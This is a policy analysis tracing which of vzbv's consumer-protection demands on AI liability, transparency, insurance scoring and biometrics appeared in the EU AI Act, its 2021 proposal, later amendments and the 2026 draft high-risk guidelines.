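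If the case is still too complex to prove after disclosure, the consumer only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can rebut the resulting presumption. For a consumer facing a secretive developer, this may come close to the reversal that vzbv wanted. The rule helps less with the burst pipes if the family cannot tell which of the three products probably failed. Under the joint liability vzbv proposed, all three companies would have had to pay.

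The directive's limits on damage matter more for vzbv's main concerns, because they exclude the harms on which vzbv had based its case for a wider scope. Under its recitals, purely economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability. The directive therefore offers no compensation for an inflated insurance premium, a refused loan or exclusion from Airbnb. Consumers would have to rely on other law, such as the GDPR or national rules on contracts and fault.

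The new rules apply to products that enter the market after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers older ones. Germany's parliament held the first reading of its implementing bill on 4 March 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026), and the law is planned to take effect on 9 December.

A second proposal, the European Commission's AI Liability Directive of September 2022, might have helped with some of the losses that product liability does not cover. It would have strengthened the position of claimants suing over harm from AI outside a contract. Parliament's consumer protection committee considered it premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would probably withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement", as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reported.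 It gave formal notice of the withdrawal on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

### Would protection make people use more AI?

vzbv presented its demands as good for the AI industry too. Consumers distrust AI because they cannot see how it reaches decisions, vzbv argued, and this distrust holds back adoption. Strict rules would create trust, and trust would create demand for European AI. The European Commission had likewise called trustworthiness a prerequisite for the uptake of digital technology, so vzbv was using an argument that its reader already accepted. It cited no survey for any of these steps.

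In its response to the Commission's next consultation, vzbv wrote that a survey by BEUC confirmed its case for strong regulation. vzbv was one of the nine national consumer groups that conducted the survey, according to BEUC's press release, *Survey* (2020). The fieldwork took place in November and December 2019, before the White Paper came out, but BEUC did not publish the results until 7 September 2020.

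BEUC's report *Artificial Intelligence* describes an online survey of just over 1,000 people in each of Belgium, Italy, Portugal and Spain, and 1,500 in each of Denmark, France, Germany, Poland and Sweden. The survey also used a postal questionnaire in the first four countries. The samples were large and weighted to match each population, so they are reasonable evidence of what people said about AI at the time. About 56 per cent of respondents had low trust in the authorities' ability to control AI. In Germany, 68 per cent had little trust that voice assistants protected their privacy.

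vzbv made some mistakes when it reported the results. It counted eight countries instead of nine, and wrote that a majority "strongly agree" that companies use AI to manipulate consumers, giving 64 per cent for Belgium, Italy, Portugal and Spain as an example. BEUC's figure combines those who agreed with those who strongly agreed. In the group of countries that included Germany it was 52 per cent. Respondents there could also choose "no opinion", an option missing from the postal questionnaire in the other four countries, so the gap between the groups may come partly from the form.

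Chivot raised more basic objections in *Opaque Poll That Negatively Frames AI Will Scare Europeans and Harm Progress*, a commentary for the think tank Center for Data Innovation. BEUC had not published the full results of its poll. It asked about bad service from automated systems but not from people, and it asked for opinions on the law although only 9 per cent of respondents felt well informed about AI. These objections weaken the findings on service quality and the law more than those on trust, since people can distrust a technology they know little about.

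Chivot also argued that regulation did not create trust, citing low trust two years after the GDPR took effect. This doesn't follow, because nobody knows how much people would have trusted AI without the GDPR. But vzbv's survey doesn't establish that regulation creates trust, either. It measured opinions once, and its published results do not show whether people avoided AI because they distrusted it, or whether new rights would have changed their minds. Some may have found it useless, as around 45 per cent saw no added value in home voice assistants.

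The trust argument also fits some of vzbv's examples badly. Consumers can decide not to buy a voice assistant, but OQ did not choose to have SCHUFA score her, and patients do not choose the software that checks their medical bills. Banks and insurers adopt these systems whether or not their customers trust them. vzbv had a better argument for such cases, which does not depend on adoption: someone who loses money or a contract because of a faulty decision should be able to find out why and challenge it.

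## Which demands reappeared in the 2021 AI Act proposal and in later law?

The Commission's 2021 proposal fully met one of vzbv's main demands, a broad definition of AI, and partly met most of the others. The final law added several more, including a right to an explanation and collective lawsuits. vzbv's leading example in 2020 was a car insurer that sets premiums by driving behaviour, and such an insurer still has no high-risk duties.

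### The choice of options in 2020

Between the White Paper and the draft law, the Commission published a list of policy options and asked for comments. vzbv answered in September 2020.

| Option | What the EU would do | vzbv's view |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing new | Discard it |
| 1 | Encourage voluntary codes | Too weak to create trust |
| 2 | Set up a voluntary label | Too weak to create trust |
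| 3(a) | Bind specific categories, such as remote biometric identification | Too narrow |
| 3(b) | Bind high-risk uses, as in the White Paper | Too narrow |
| 3(c) | Bind all AI applications | Preferred |

vzbv wanted "light" duties, such as transparency, for every system under option 3(c), and stricter ones as the risk rose. Against voluntary codes it cited a German survey on discrimination by AI, in which 55 per cent of respondents favoured stronger regulation, 47 per cent mandatory certification and 7 per cent voluntary codes.

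In the impact assessment for its proposal, the Commission compared a revised list of options and chose one it called 3+, which combined binding duties for high-risk AI with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. It also considered binding rules for all AI, but only as requirements that would apply regardless of risk, whereas vzbv had asked for duties graded by risk. Rules that treat a spam filter like a credit score are easy to reject as excessive, but rejecting them doesn't settle whether graded duties would have worked.

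### Nine demands and the 2021 proposal

| vzbv's demand in 2020 | The 2021 proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Broad definition of AI | Article 3(1) and Annex I cover machine learning, logic-based and statistical methods | Met |
| No sector condition | Article 6 and Annex III list high-risk uses, grouped in eight areas | Partly met |
| Graded levels | Bans (Article 5), high-risk duties (Articles 8–29), labels (Article 52), voluntary codes (Article 69) | Partly met |
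| Economic and group harm | Article 7 considers how many people a system could harm, but only in their health, safety or fundamental rights | Partly met |
| Insurance and consumer scoring | Annex III, point 5(b), covers credit scoring but not insurance | Partly met |
| Individual explanation | None for consumers; Article 13 information goes to professional users | Absent |
| Public information | Article 60 creates a public database of high-risk systems | Partly met |
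| Biometric limits on private firms | Annex III, point 1, makes remote identification high-risk; the ban in Article 5(1)(d) covers only law enforcement | Partly met |
| Technical support for regulators | Articles 56–59 create a European board to share expertise and require states to fund their authorities | Partly met |

The 2021 proposal gave vzbv most of what it wanted on the sector condition. Credit scoring, whose status under the White Paper was unclear, was now listed as a high-risk use. However, Article 7 allowed the Commission to add new uses only within the eight listed areas. A harmful use outside them would need a new law, which is close to vzbv's original complaint about sector lists.

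vzbv got very little on economic harm. The Commission would consider the number of people affected when it updated the list of high-risk AI systems, so the single parents in vzbv's example would count as a large group. But a small surcharge does not endanger their health or safety, so it would matter only if it infringed a fundamental right, such as protection from discrimination.

The proposal's high-risk list did not cover the telematic tariff. The Commission had dropped the step of the White Paper's test that the tariff would probably have failed, but the list that replaced it left out insurance.

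### Is a labelling duty a level of risk?

Whether the proposal had graded levels depends on how one counts Article 52. The article required companies to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system or when software was reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric features, and to label deepfakes. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online summary of the law, treats these duties as a separate level and lists four in total: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or no risk.

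vzbv disagreed. In vzbv's *Artificial Intelligence Needs Real World Regulation* (2021), its detailed response of 5 August, it called Article 52 insufficient as a "medium-risk" category because it only required labels in three areas. vzbv wanted a separate category with its own requirements for systems that did not belong on the high-risk list.

vzbv has the better argument. Article 52 had none of the risk assessments or audits on level 2 of the Data Ethics Commission's scale, and only a thin version of its transparency duties. It also applied to types of system, whatever harm they could do. A chatbot needed the same label whether it sold socks or advised people on their debts, and a system could be subject to Article 52 and the high-risk duties at once. A moderately harmful pricing system that did not talk to customers, read their emotions or produce deepfakes needed no label at all.

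Still, the proposal was less binary than the White Paper, because it banned the highest-risk practices outright and set some binding duties below the high-risk threshold. vzbv had asked for both, although it wanted much more regulation below the threshold.

### vzbv's verdicts in 2021

In its first reaction to the April proposal, vzbv called the approach "too weak and not ambitious enough". Klaus Müller, its executive director, complained that the draft neglected economic damage from systems that shut consumers out of whole markets. He also objected that companies could mostly check their own high-risk systems.

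In the August paper, vzbv was more positive about the definition of AI, which it asked legislators to keep. It wanted the high-risk list extended to all insurance, including claims handling; automated investment, payment and debt collection; access to housing and social security; and any scoring that decides whether consumers can use a service.

Some of vzbv's examples were stronger than those it gave in 2020. Consumers had complained about a large payment provider that rejected their transfers, apparently because the payment reference did not match exactly, and then sent debt collectors. vzbv only presumed that software made these decisions, but the complaints were real, whereas its 2020 example of a restaurant owner misjudged by Airbnb was hypothetical. It also cited the insurer Lemonade, which had analysed customers' videos for "non-verbal cues" of fraud. After criticism, Lemonade said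 it used facial recognition only to catch people making several claims.

vzbv had also found the argument about biometric data that its 2020 filing lacked. The draft defined emotion recognition through the GDPR's narrow notion of biometric data. Software that judged a shopper's mood from the speed and pitch of her voice, without data that could identify her, might therefore escape even the labelling duty. vzbv asked for a definition based on personal data, and for a ban on emotion recognition by private companies with exceptions for uses such as healthcare.

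The filing had been vague on trade, but vzbv now warned that rules under discussion at the World Trade Organization could protect source code from disclosure and so hinder audits.

Another demand, independent conformity assessment for every high-risk system, had become more prominent since the filing. vzbv had already called for independent testing in September 2020, but the proposal made the issue urgent by allowing self-assessment in most cases. The main exceptions were remote biometric identification and products that already needed outside checks. vzbv argued that technical standards could not capture subtle discrimination, which may depend on how a developer collected and cleaned the data. It also wanted civil society groups to be able to trigger an independent audit if they had reasonable grounds for suspicion.

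As evidence of public support, vzbv cited a survey by the TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies. In it, 85 per cent of German consumers said that AI systems should reach the market only after independent auditors had checked their safety, and 17 per cent considered self-assessment sufficient. The figures add up to 102 per cent, so they probably come from separate questions. The association's members sell inspections, so they have an interest in the result. The survey is fair evidence that people like the idea of independent checks, but it doesn't show that such checks would find the hidden discrimination that worried vzbv.

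vzbv's other demand concerned lawsuits. In November 2020, after vzbv had written its filing, the EU adopted a directive that lets qualified consumer associations sue on behalf of many people when a company breaks one of the EU laws in its annex. The draft AI Act did not add itself to that annex. vzbv asked for this change and pointed to its own record, including the €830 million settlement that it had reached with Volkswagen for German consumers.

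### Did vzbv influence the proposal?

It is unconfirmed whether the Commission's impact assessment cites the filing. A citation would show that officials had read it, but not that they changed a provision because of it. The Commission received more than 130 comments on the policy options alone, so vzbv was one of many respondents.

Others shared most of the demands that succeeded. BEUC and the German government had also criticised the sector condition, so the Commission could have dropped it even without vzbv's response. The definition of AI was the one demand that the proposal fully met, but it is poor evidence of vzbv's influence because its wording resembles the definition that the OECD had adopted in 2019. vzbv's own term, algorithm-based decision-making, did not become the basis of the law.

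The 2021 proposal left out three of vzbv's more distinctive demands. It had no special rules for the analysis of sweat and breath, did not recognise economic loss as a reason to extend the high-risk list, and did not require individual explanations for consumers. At least one of these would probably have appeared if the Commission had relied heavily on vzbv's filing. The filing may still have had a smaller effect by adding weight to positions that officials already found persuasive.

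### What the final law added

The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, negotiated changes until 2024, and several moved the law towards vzbv's position. These changes came after vzbv's August paper, but others had again made similar demands. On biometrics, vzbv had expressly joined a call by the EU's data protection authorities.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. They can ask the company or authority using the system to explain its role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't provide the same right. Since the GDPR already covers automated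 decisions, Article 86 mainly helps people whose case a human decided with the help of AI.

Article 86 also places the duty to explain on the deployer, which vzbv had left vague. A borrower who was refused a loan would therefore ask her bank. But the right covers only systems on the high-risk list, and not all of those, so a driver cannot use it to find out why her telematics insurance premium rose.

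**Insurance.** Annex III now includes AI used for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Motor, home and liability insurance are missing.

The 2021 proposal banned social scoring only for public authorities, but the final ban in Article 5(1)(c) also applies to private companies. It covers scoring people on their behaviour or personality over time if the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context. Airbnb's patented trustworthiness score might fall under the ban if the company used it to reject guests, but a credit score based on payment history probably would not.

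The final AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons, and classifies it as high-risk elsewhere, including in shops. Its definition of biometric data no longer requires that the data identify the person, so the law now covers cameras used to detect an anonymous shopper's mood. vzbv had wanted a ban in consumer markets, but the new definition closes much of the loophole it described in 2021.

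vzbv had complained that the draft banned manipulative systems only if they were meant to distort behaviour and caused physical or psychological harm. The final text also covers systems that distort behaviour without being meant to, and it refers to "significant harm", which can be financial. The bans therefore cover economic harm, but the criteria for extending the high-risk list still concern health, safety and fundamental rights.

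The AI Act amends the 2020 directive on collective actions, as its full title states (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Act is now in that directive's annex, as vzbv requested, so an association such as vzbv can take collective action over breaches of the Act that harm consumers.

vzbv did not get independent assessment for all high-risk systems, and most providers of systems listed in Annex III can still assess themselves. Nor did it get a ban on face recognition by private companies in public places. The law does prohibit building face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet, a practice that vzbv had illustrated in 2021 with the company Clearview.

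### The 2025 request to extend the high-risk list

The Commission can still add high-risk uses only within the eight areas, but it has to review the list every year. When it asked for suggestions in 2025, vzbv's *Public Consultation of the European Commission on High-Risk AI Systems* (2025) proposed three additions:

- underwriting and pricing in insurance other than life and health
- payment and debt collection
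- access to housing

vzbv fitted its request to the eight areas. It presented housing as an "essential service" because the fifth area covers access to essential private and public services. Its list was also shorter than in 2021. It no longer included automated investment or consumer scoring in general, and it did not name insurance claims handling.

vzbv opposed removing any existing use and wanted emotion recognition to include systems that don't rely on biometric data. A companion chatbot that infers a user's feelings from her voice is covered, but one that infers them from typed messages is not. vzbv feared that such a bot could encourage dangerous behaviour, and that gambling sites could use similar software to get people to bet more. The distinction is hard to defend from the user's point of view, since what she types may reveal more than her tone of voice. A definition that covered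 all text would be very wide, however. It could include a customer service program that only sorts angry emails from polite ones.

vzbv also gave ten examples of biometric systems that it thought already belonged on the list. One was emotion analysis in call centres, which it said more than 10 per cent of German call centres used. Another was face recognition that links a shopper to her past purchases or offers her a personal price. A weaker example was a front door that opens when it recognises the resident's face. The law exempts systems that only confirm a person's identity, so vzbv had to argue that some locks also scan neighbours and postal workers. vzbv's *Konsultation* (2025), an email to the German economics ministry, passed on the same examples on the day of the response.

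### Delays and draft guidelines in 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of 8 July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, later amended the AI Act, mainly to change its timetable. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, the regulation postponed the high-risk duties for uses in Annex III by 16 months and did not undo any rules already in force. It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

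The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, confirms that the new date for Annex III is 2 December 2027. The date was delayed partly because the technical standards are late. Consumers will probably not be able to rely on Article 86 before then either, because the right applies only to systems classed as high-risk. High-risk duties will generally not apply to systems already on the market by that date unless their design changes significantly.

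The European Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* on 19 May 2026. The part on employment supports vzbv's earlier argument about decisions prepared by AI systems. It treats a decision as covered even if a manager formally takes it, provided that she "significantly relies" on the system's output, so an employer could not avoid the high-risk duties just by having someone sign off on the result.

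The draft is less helpful to vzbv on insurance. *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (Actuarial Association of Europe, 2026) reported that the draft extends the insurance entry to personal pensions but leaves out non-life insurance and all claims handling. If the final version keeps these limits, a patient whose health insurer wrongly rejects a bill will have no right to an explanation under Article 86, even though the software that priced her policy is high-risk.

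The actuaries questioned both limits. They pointed out that the same model, applied to the same risk, could be classified as high-risk under one type of contract and unregulated under another. They also suggested adding claims systems whose automated decisions materially affect access to promised benefits. Because actuaries build and supervise insurers' models, their view supports vzbv's position more strongly than another consumer group's agreement would.

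But the Actuarial Association of Europe also wanted to exempt many of those models. It argued that established statistical methods, including the generalised linear models that insurers use to estimate risk, generally do not meet the legal definition of AI when people configure and supervise them. vzbv had warned in 2020 that companies would try to escape the law in this way. If the argument succeeds, adding motor insurance to Annex III would still not cover telematic tariffs that use a conventional formula, because they would not count as AI.

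In the consultation on the draft, which closed in July 2026, the Commission also asked again which uses it should add to Annex III, so vzbv's three requests remain open. The law firm commentary *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (SRD Rechtsanwälte, 2026) notes that the guidelines have no formal timetable for adoption and will not be binding once adopted, although authorities are likely to follow them.
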